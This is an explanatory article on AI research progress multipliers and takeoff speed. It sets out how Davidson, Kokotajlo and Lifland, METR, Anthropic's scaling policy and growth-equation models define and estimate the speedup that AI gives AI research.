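# AI research progress multipliers as a measure of takeoff

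## AI takeoff and how AI research is done

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability in key kinds of work to AI far beyond it. A one-month takeoff would be fast and a fifty-year one slow. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems can work on AI. Better systems do more of the research that produces still better systems, so progress may feed on itself. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten explained that without this feedback loop, earlier gains would not speed up later ones and the field would advance at a steady rate. A research progress multiplier is meant to quantify the loop. It is how many times faster a laboratory improves its algorithms, data and training methods with AI's help than without it.

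### Milestones and rates

The more familiar way to measure a takeoff is to count the years between two milestones. The main figure in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the number of years between the point at which AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could take over the rest. This figure is easy to grasp, but, as Davidson conceded, the endpoints are fairly arbitrary. The starting point could just as reasonably be 10% or 30%, so two forecasters who agree exactly about how fast AI will improve can report takeoffs of quite different lengths.

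Takeoff speed can instead be measured by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Davidson thought this definition less arbitrary and used similar measures for "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's effects on the world. He trusted them less for measuring the growth of AI's abilities. Building a house takes materials as well as thought, so in his growth model a jump from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Economic effects might also appear only long after dangerous abilities.

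Davidson listed another kind of measure, which compares the intellectual work that people and AI systems produce together in a month with what the people would have produced alone. If the joint output is twice as large, AI's "value add" is 2X, and takeoff can be defined as the time this ratio takes to rise from 2 to 10. These thresholds are also round numbers, but the ratio has a value at every moment, including now, and it can be estimated without settling what counts as human-level AI. When the work is AI research, the ratio measures part of the feedback loop itself, whereas output figures measure one of the loop's later effects. However, the ratio is hard to observe. Davidson warned that most such quantities were not straightforward to measure, and that they risked being artefacts of a growth model with no firm counterpart in reality.

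### The research loop

The following example shows the kind of work AI would speed up at a frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different form of attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another) would use less computing power without making the model worse. She writes the code, trains one small model with it and another without it, and compares the two. If the result is ambiguous or the code has a bug, she repeats the process. If the idea works, she tries it on a larger model, and if it still works, it goes into the recipe for the company's next large model.

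The eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described their work as a cycle from hypothesis to experiment to result. One had spent at least a month on variants of more efficient attention. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming good hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that this takes much less time than carrying out the work. All eight, including the senior researchers, found coding and debugging time-consuming. Planning can still be decisive, because even flawless engineering is wasted on a bad idea. The division of hours has also presumably shifted since 2024. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

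Experiments usually start small. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical month of AI research. Each of several teams does one small training run a week and debugs its code on tiny runs in between. The most promising ideas move up to larger tests, and those that succeed go into the big training run that produces the next model. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

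The larger tests matter because some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current and former employees of leading AI companies. One researcher said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory therefore cannot do all its research on small models. The research institute Epoch AI cited the need to check whether algorithms scale as one reason experiments use so much computing power.

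Published accounts disagree about how much of a laboratory's computing power goes into large training runs. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch, most of it does. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that AI models themselves produce) and other research work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI based it on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Still, even if the final runs cost three times as much, they would have taken less than a third of the total. The estimate deserves more weight than the sketch, which Kokotajlo and Lifland offered only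 as an illustration.

### What goes in and what comes out

The most obvious input to this process is labour, which includes having ideas, writing code, watching runs and interpreting the results. Headcount measures it badly because a few top researchers may drive the biggest innovations. Davidson suggested in an interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that these researchers might number only in the "double digits", and Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to win such people from its rivals.

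AI research also depends on computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Laboratories use experiment compute to test ideas and training compute to produce the final model. Both require buying or renting scarce chips, and both can grow quickly without help from AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A laboratory with that much more to spend on experiments might well speed up its research even if AI wrote none of its code.

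Data is hard to classify because it is both an input to AI research and a product of it. Companies once trained models on raw text from the web. Now they filter that text heavily, mix it carefully, and add synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Forecasters therefore generally count improvements in data as part of research output.

That output is software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same compute. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was software progress, and so was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A laboratory can also get a better model by training it with more compute, so forecasters measure both kinds of gain in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software.

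Suppose last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some level of ability, and this year's methods need 25, an efficiency gain of 4. If the laboratory also trains this year's model with 200 units, the model's effective compute is 4 × 200 = 800 units, meaning last year's methods would have needed 800 units to produce an equally capable model. Effective compute has grown eightfold since last year. Hardware contributed a factor of 2 (one doubling), and software research contributed a factor of 4 (two doublings).

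Davidson broke the hardware part down further, into the money spent on a training run and the number of operations that a dollar buys. In a worked example, he assumed that spending grows at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. As continuous growth rates, these add up to 110%, so effective compute rises a millionfold in about thirteen years. If algorithmic efficiency alone grows five times as fast, the sum becomes 30 + 40 + 200 = 270%, and the same millionfold rise takes about five years. Overall progress is only about two and a half times as fast, because spending and operations per dollar grow at the same rates as before. A multiplier on software progress is therefore larger than the resulting multiplier on overall AI progress, as long as chips contribute anything.

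The size of the difference depends on how fast software progress already is. Davidson's illustrative 40% is equivalent to about 1.5 times a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimated the actual pace at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It first surveyed published estimates for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), whose error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300. The evidence is poor because laboratories seldom disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks saturate too soon to show long trends, and almost no public data covers post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a reasoning one. Still, several different methods agree on a pace of several times a year, which makes that rough figure somewhat more credible.

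The efficiency gain may also depend on scale. The newsletter essay cites experiments in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of network, at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends. If gains do grow with scale in this way, some of the progress attributed to new ideas came from using a few old ideas in larger training runs. The multiplier is the pace of progress with AI divided by the pace without it, so an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. This error would not cancel, because AI assistance adds labour, and labour alone cannot speed up the share of the gains that came from larger training runs.

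### From growth models to a named multiplier

Davidson's report started from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra that treated algorithmic progress as a steady exponential decline in the compute that a given ability requires. Davidson made progress depend on research effort instead, and let AI systems supply some of that effort before they could supply all of it. In January 2023 he published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons he drew from a draft of the report.

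Davidson compared research with AI to a world without it because people and AI systems complement each other, so their joint output has no natural division into a human share and a machine share. If output were the number of people multiplied by the number of AI systems, for instance, asking what fraction the machines contributed would make no sense. His unit was instead the number of people who, working without AI, would have matched the joint result. "Without AI" excluded only systems developed after 2020, since people already relied on older ones. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and that software progress might become roughly ten times faster once AI could do all the research.

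A model like this depends on how research responds to a large increase in labour, and in 2024 forecasters began asking AI researchers about this. In March of that year, five researchers gave interviews that Forethought later published. They were asked to imagine that every employee of their company had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply labour by 900. They guessed that AI progress as a whole might go 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Forethought had found the five through its own professional networks and thought them most representative of people who expect rapid progress, so 20 is not a cautious upper estimate, but it is still far below the 900-fold increase in labour.

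In interviews published that August, Owen asked eight researchers about the next five years of ordinary work. They agreed that the speedup would come from automating engineering but disagreed about nearly everything else. Two expected AI agents to implement and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might automate half or more of their current work. Another thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit.

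Kokotajlo and Lifland named the measure in April 2025, when they used an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to describe the speed of research at each stage of their scenario. Davidson's measure covered all intellectual work, but theirs covers only AI software. They also excluded any significant growth in compute from the comparison, so buying more chips does not raise a laboratory's multiplier. They acknowledged that their numbers relied heavily on intuitive judgement, and they published a revamped model at the end of 2025.

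METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, used a different measure. In August 2025 it asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely the growth of effective compute was to accelerate, for instance threefold. That growth can accelerate because AI systems are doing good research, but also because someone has built a very large data centre.

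## What a research progress multiplier is

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the progress multiplier by comparing how fast the leading AI project would make algorithmic progress with free use of AI and without AI's help. By algorithmic progress they mean getting better at turning compute into capabilities, and in both cases the project can add almost no compute. The multiplier is the number N for which N weeks of algorithmic progress with "no post-2024 AIs" speeding it up equal one week with them. If a project would need five weeks without those AIs to make the progress it now makes in one, N is 5.

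The multiplier accounts for compute bottlenecks. If AI agents write code in minutes but the experiments still take a week to run, the multiplier stays low. It leaves out diminishing returns, which arise because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a multiplier of 5, next year could therefore still bring much less than five times last year's progress. One reason for leaving them out is that the obvious adjustments give very different answers depending on, for instance, whether one takes the logarithm of the measure of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to allow for diminishing returns elsewhere, when they estimated how long people working alone would need for each stage of research.

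They suggested limiting compute scaling to around 1%, with the largest training run growing by no more than 1% in total, and only to test improved algorithms. Without such a limit, both versions of the project would improve partly by using more chips, and the ratio between them would understate how much AI had sped up software progress. They conceded that the limit may be too strict and that the boundary is hard to define precisely. For example, some methods help only in much larger models, so discovering one is of little use to a project that cannot train models of that size.

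### Which uses of AI the baseline allows

Every frontier laboratory's current methods depend on AI. Companies use models to write synthetic data, and reasoning models learn partly from material that other models generate or grade. If the no-AI project had to do without these uses, its training recipe might stop working. The multiplier would then be enormous even if AI had never helped researchers develop ideas or write code.

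Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by letting AI keep a "static role" in the no-AI project. A model may still produce synthetic data, take part in distillation (in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs), or be the subject of an experiment. It may not improve the training process or help people think of, rank or run experiments. They aim to credit AI only with the kind of work that human researchers do now.

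This distinction is less clear when a better model takes over an old task. Suppose a laboratory's recipe calls for a model to write ten million practice problems, and a newer model writes much better ones. The recipe hasn't changed, so the use looks static, but the gain comes from a newer AI system. An agent that designs thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, is even harder to classify. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that building richer environments should count towards the speedup, even though it adds nothing to scientific understanding. But few companies would have paid people to build so many by hand, so this is not really work that researchers do now. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that their clarifications seemed inelegant and invited better ones.

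The multiplier also depends on the baseline's cut-off year. A ban on post-2024 AI lets the project use every system that existed by the end of 2024, including the chatbots and coding assistants that researchers already used. A stricter baseline would remove all AI developed after 2022, and Davidson's went back to 2020. Speedups from successive generations of AI multiply. If the systems of 2023 and 2024 made research 1.2 times as fast, and later ones made it 1.5 times as fast again, the multiplier would be 1.5 with a 2024 cut-off and 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 with a 2022 cut-off.

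Kokotajlo and Lifland were somewhat inconsistent about this, since the heading of their summary table describes the multiplier as a speedup over "humans-only" research. The inconsistency hardly affects a forecast of 25, where the other uncertainties are far larger than a factor of 1.2, but it matters a good deal for a laboratory whose multiplier is between 1 and 2. Two people may report different numbers for that laboratory only because they removed different AI systems from the baseline.

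### Dismissed staff, new chips and impossible discoveries

The definition must also specify who staffs the no-AI project. If it is the company's actual employees, layoffs can raise the multiplier even when the AI is no better and research is no faster. Suppose a company's researchers would make one unit of progress a month without AI and make ten with it, for a multiplier of 10. The company then lays off most of them because AI does their work. Those who remain would make only half a unit a month without AI but still make about ten with it, so the multiplier doubles to about 20.

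Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to make better use of large amounts of compute than people do, so adding chips can have a similar effect. Suppose a new data centre would raise the pace of unaided research from 1 to 1.3 and the pace of AI-assisted research from 5 to 8. The ratio would rise from 5 to about 6.2 without any improvement in the AI.

To exclude these effects, they start every company from the same baseline. This is the workforce and compute that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, would have if past growth trends continued and nobody automated any research. They then add the AI systems of the company they are measuring. Any hypothetical new researchers have time to adapt to the company and its AI. The growth trend determines how many chips the project has when the comparison starts, and the 1% limit keeps that number from growing much during the comparison.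 Firing people or buying chips therefore doesn't change a company's multiplier.

This choice makes the measure less realistic, because the multiplier does not apply to the labour a company actually employs and does not show how far research would slow if the AI stopped working tomorrow. A company that had hired far fewer people than the trend implies, because AI did the work, would slow by more than its multiplier suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged the trade-off and called their rule the "least bad solution" they had found. For a company that still hires at its usual rate, the projected workforce is close to the actual one, so comparing the company with and without AI gives much the same answer.

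Once AI discovers things that people never could, the multiplier N is infinite, whichever human workforce AI is compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared such discoveries with those of human civilisation, which chimpanzees could not have made in any length of time. Their scenario nevertheless shows a multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035, which they suggested reading as a blend of some domains where it is 1,000, some where it is higher and some where it is infinite. The blend cannot be an ordinary average, because a single infinite term would make the average infinite.

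By definition, N weeks of unaided work must yield the same amount of progress, but not necessarily the same discoveries, so people might match an AI's gain by a slower route. If there is no such route, the ratio has no finite value, and Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were unsure how to handle that case. This problem arises at the far end of their forecast, while a multiplier of 2 or 5 can describe work that people could have done more slowly.

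### Faster than before and faster than without AI

A research progress multiplier compares the current pace of progress with what the pace would be now without AI's help. It is easy to confuse with historical acceleration, which compares the current pace with a past one. Suppose software progress used to run at a pace of 1. Ideas have since become harder to find, so without AI the pace would now be 0.8. With AI, it is 1.6. Historical acceleration is 1.6 ÷ 1 = 1.6, while the multiplier is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2.

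Historical acceleration equals the multiplier times the change that would have happened without AI, in this case 2 × 0.8. If hiring and more experiment compute alone would instead have raised the pace to 1.3, the same observed pace of 1.6 implies a multiplier of only about 1.2. If the pace would have halved without AI but has stayed level, the multiplier is 2 and there is no historical acceleration.

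Researchers can estimate historical acceleration from data, for example by plotting the test scores of successive models, though they may disagree about which tests to use. They can't observe the no-AI pace, so estimating the multiplier also requires an argument about causes. METR's 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is an example of historical acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has summarised the finding.

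### Software progress and overall progress

The *AI 2027* multiplier covers only software, so overall AI progress speeds up by less. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about half of current AI progress comes from training compute. For example, effective compute might double four times in a year without AI's help, twice because of better software and twice because of larger training runs. A software multiplier of 5 would raise the software doublings from two to ten and leave the other two unchanged. The total would be twelve doublings instead of four, so overall progress would be 3 times as fast.

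If software supplies a share *s* of progress at the no-AI pace and the software multiplier is *m*, overall progress is *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, this gives 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. With *s* = 0.7, the same multiplier gives 3.8. The formula assumes that compute keeps growing on its old trend. If compute stopped growing, the software multiplier would still be 5, but with *s* = 0.5 overall progress would be only 2.5 times the no-AI pace.

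Kokotajlo and Lifland used a shortcut to convert an overall speedup into a software multiplier. Forethought's interviewees had guessed how much faster AI progress as a whole would go with a vast digital workforce, and Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled these guesses. The shortcut works well for large speedups. An overall speedup of 5 corresponds to a software multiplier of 9 by the formula and 10 by the shortcut. For small speedups, the shortcut's result is too high. An overall speedup of 1.5 corresponds to a software multiplier of 2 by the formula and 3 by the shortcut. Comparing published estimates of modest speedups therefore requires checking whether they concern software or AI progress as a whole.

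### A threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on public forecasting platforms. The survey covered all sources of AI progress combined. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Six years of progress in two is a threefold acceleration, or a year's progress every four months. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet this threshold.

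In METR's version of effective compute, a team trying to match a later model with older algorithms gets about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. It is hard to tell when two models perform equally well, especially if one is far more capable than the other. Earlier studies often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses gains from post-training, such as those of reasoning models. METR instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Since nobody has convened the panel, forecasters had to predict its judgment as well as how AI would develop.

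If half of progress comes from compute, and both compute growth and unaided software progress stay on trend, tripling the overall rate of progress requires a software multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this value to a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding of the best human engineer faster and cheaply. Extra data centres could also meet METR's threshold, but the participants doubted that physical compute would speed up much. They expected post-training to be the most likely source of any rapid acceleration, so in practice their forecasts are mostly about software.

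The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Assuming that AI had succeeded on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

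These figures are weak evidence about the future. Only eighteen people took part, METR acknowledged that the experts were not representative of the field, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition differently. METR's introduction may have added to the confusion by describing a threefold acceleration as making as much progress every year as in the three years up to GPT-5. This matches the formal question only if progress in those three years was as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024.

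The participants also disagreed about what a given acceleration would imply. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The superforecasters were split on this and doubted that even such an AI would soon transform energy use or cause a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median superforecaster gave each of the survey's four extreme events a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Their forecasts still differed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration.

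### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as a safety threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

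For this second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate AI capabilities that is twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without "significant AI contributions to AI R&D" and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity. Finally, the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues.

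In a footnote, Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Double the rate would then mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3). On these figures, a doubling that came entirely from AI research would take a software multiplier of 3, compared with 5 for METR's threefold acceleration.

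Anthropic has revised the wording repeatedly. In February 2026 it described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", the same period METR had used. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The policy now also contains a warning that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

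A July revision addressed the difference between historical acceleration and the multiplier. Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than progress without AI tools, because a steady pace gives some reason to expect that AI's contribution will keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a company could have a large multiplier for years without runaway self-improvement.

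The invented cases below, which concern overall AI progress, illustrate what the two baselines exclude. The fastest earlier pace is 1 in each.

| Case | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Compared with the fastest earlier pace | Compared with the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| AI only just offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
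| AI adds to a boom in chips and hiring | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AI doubles an otherwise steady pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the last case doubles the pace on both comparisons. Whether the boom qualifies is debatable, even if everyone agrees on the measurements, because "the rate we'd expect" is ambiguous. If it means the rate that the company's present staff and chips would achieve without AI, the boom doesn't qualify, because 2.0 is well short of twice 1.3. But then the separate condition about automation would be nearly redundant, since any progress beyond that rate would already be due to AI. The phrase may instead mean an ordinary forecast made before the boom, perhaps a pace of 1. The boom could then qualify, because AI supplied 0.7 of the 1.0 increase in pace, which might count as substantial.

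Anthropic also does not need to wait for the measurements, since it may "observe or expect" the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

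## From a multiplier to a takeoff speed

A progress multiplier measures how fast research is going but not how much research remains. To get a takeoff speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed a series of milestones for AI, estimated how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help, and divided those times by a multiplier that rises along the way.

### The schedule in *AI 2027*

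The series starts with the superhuman coder. An AI system meets the full definition if a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research work, including choosing experiments. On a logarithmic scale of skill, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

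Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 and the superhuman researcher a multiplier of 25, based on guesses about separate speedups and small surveys of AI researchers. To estimate the next multiplier, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher rather than its median one. Two speedups of that size multiply to about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. They used a rougher version of the same reasoning to multiply by another 8 for superintelligence.

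| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Simulated median time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The human-only times assume a fixed number of researchers and fixed hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first of these times by weighing several cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, people might need one to four years if it lacked only skills that a company could teach it without extra compute, or two to fifteen years if the missing skills required much more training compute or a new scientific idea.

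The later times come from arithmetic on cumulative effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, the field would have put in about 10 years of research at its 2025 rate, and that people would need about 5 more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. Cumulative effort would then grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as wide, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years. They used the same calculation to get 95 years for the last gap.

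### Dividing by a rising multiplier

The first gap of 4 years would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at 25. The estimate falls between these because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland modeled this rise as exponential.

Suppose the gap consists of four pieces, each worth a year of human work. The multiplier grows about 1.5-fold across each piece, from 5 to 7.5, 11.2, 16.7 and finally 25. The first piece therefore takes about 2.0 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. Together they take 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. In general, if people would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the gap takes

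*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) ÷ ln(*m*₂/*m*₁) years.

For the first gap this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61 = 0.40.

The simulated median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because the simulation includes the 15% of cases with no gap. Counting those cases lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the median wait to about 0.34 years.

The simulation seems to tie the multiplier to the progress made so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the multiplier rises "over time", which could also mean that it grows exponentially with calendar time. The first gap fits both versions, since the calendar version gives 0.32 years, which also rounds to 0.3. For the later gaps, the formula above gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, matching the simulated medians, while the calendar version gives 0.19 and 0.11.

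### A high multiplier and a rising one

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work, which the formula converts to about ten months. This assumes that the multiplier keeps rising. If it stayed at 5, the same work would take nearly 24 years. If it rose to 25 and then stopped, the work would take about five years.

A laboratory with a multiplier of 2 is not necessarily in a takeoff. Suppose that people alone would need 2 years for the next advance, 4 for the one after and 8 for the third, because ideas get harder to find. A constant multiplier of 2 halves these waits to 1, 2 and 4 years, so progress still slows down. If the multiplier doubles with each advance, from 2 to 4 to 8, every wait is 1 year and progress is steady. The waits shrink only if the multiplier rises faster than the difficulty. If it rises from 2 to 8 to 32, for example, the waits are 1 year, 6 months and 3 months.

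The *AI 2027* schedule is of this last kind. The human-only time grows about fivefold from each gap to the next. The average multiplier is about 10 in the first gap, then grows more than sixfold and then ninefold. The forecast of a fast takeoff depends on the multiplier growing faster than the human-only time, and both sets of numbers are partly guesswork.

### The growth equation

Economists write the same race between AI's help and the growing difficulty of research as an equation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used a standard one from the economics of innovation. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The equation is

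d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the effective amount of research labour, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the labour makes progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time the software doubles in quality, the growth rate from the same labour falls by a factor of 2^β.

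Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. Chan and colleagues assumed that *E* then grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ through extra labour and slows it by a factor of 2^β because ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that *r* = λ/β is above 1. λ determines how fast the multiplier rises, and β determines how fast the pace without AI falls.

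The runs below use β = 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues used for how long software progress currently takes to double the efficiency of training compute.

| Doubling of software quality | Months when *r* = 0.7 | Months when *r* = 1 | Months when *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
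| Fourth | 8.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| All five | 36 | 22.5 | 14 |

All three laboratories have fully automated their research and start improving at the same pace. After five doublings, the laboratory with *r* = 1.4 is improving four times as fast as at the start, and the one with *r* = 0.7 is improving only about a third as fast.

### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues took their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. At that rate, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

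The evidence for this is thin. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only one excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a subfield, which is a crude proxy. A λ of 1.40 is also surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves warned that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, *r* would still be 1.4, but the tenfold speedup would take more than two and a half years.

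Kokotajlo and Lifland's schedule implies a much higher *r*, about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and has since fallen to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the difference mainly to how software progress is measured. Davidson started from gains in efficiency, meaning how much less compute new methods need to do what old ones did, then doubled his estimate to allow for new abilities. They thought doubling was not enough, because old methods might never reach some of the new abilities with any amount of compute. Their example was the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. This is a good reason to suspect that efficiency figures understate *r*, but it does not establish a value of 4, which comes from their guess that people would need 5 years to get from a median researcher to a superhuman one. A guess of 10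 years would give about 2.3 by the same calculation.

### Whether a multiplier of 2 is enough

In early 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that nobody could rule out that takeoff had already begun. He thought it plausible that AI was already doubling the speed of research at the most advanced laboratory, and an *r* of 1.6 was well within the error bars of most of Epoch AI's estimates. With these two values, a calculator on Forethought's website projected the equivalent of nearly 1,000 times as much software engineering labour within 12 months, and 1,000,000 times as much within 19. He pointed out that even the millionfold increase would amount to only about six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

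One critic replied that the calculator starts from full automation, so it should not be applied to laboratories where people still do much of the work. Kwa answered that the underlying model was general enough to cover both periods. The critic accepted that the model might cover both in principle, but not with an *r* of 1.6 today.

A simple case suggests that the critic was right about the numbers. Suppose that people supply one unit of research labour and AI supplies another, so AI has doubled the total. Doubling the AI's labour then raises the total from 2 to 3, a factor of 1.5. At the starting point, a 1% increase in AI labour adds only 0.5% to the total, so an *r* of 1.6 behaves like an *r* of 0.8, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The effective value passes 1 only when AI supplies more than five eighths of the labour. The example leaves out that people and AI systems complement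 each other, and that better AI takes over tasks people used to do, which strengthens the loop. Even so, a multiplier of 2 could fall short of takeoff and still be fairly close to it.

### Measuring the loop before full automation

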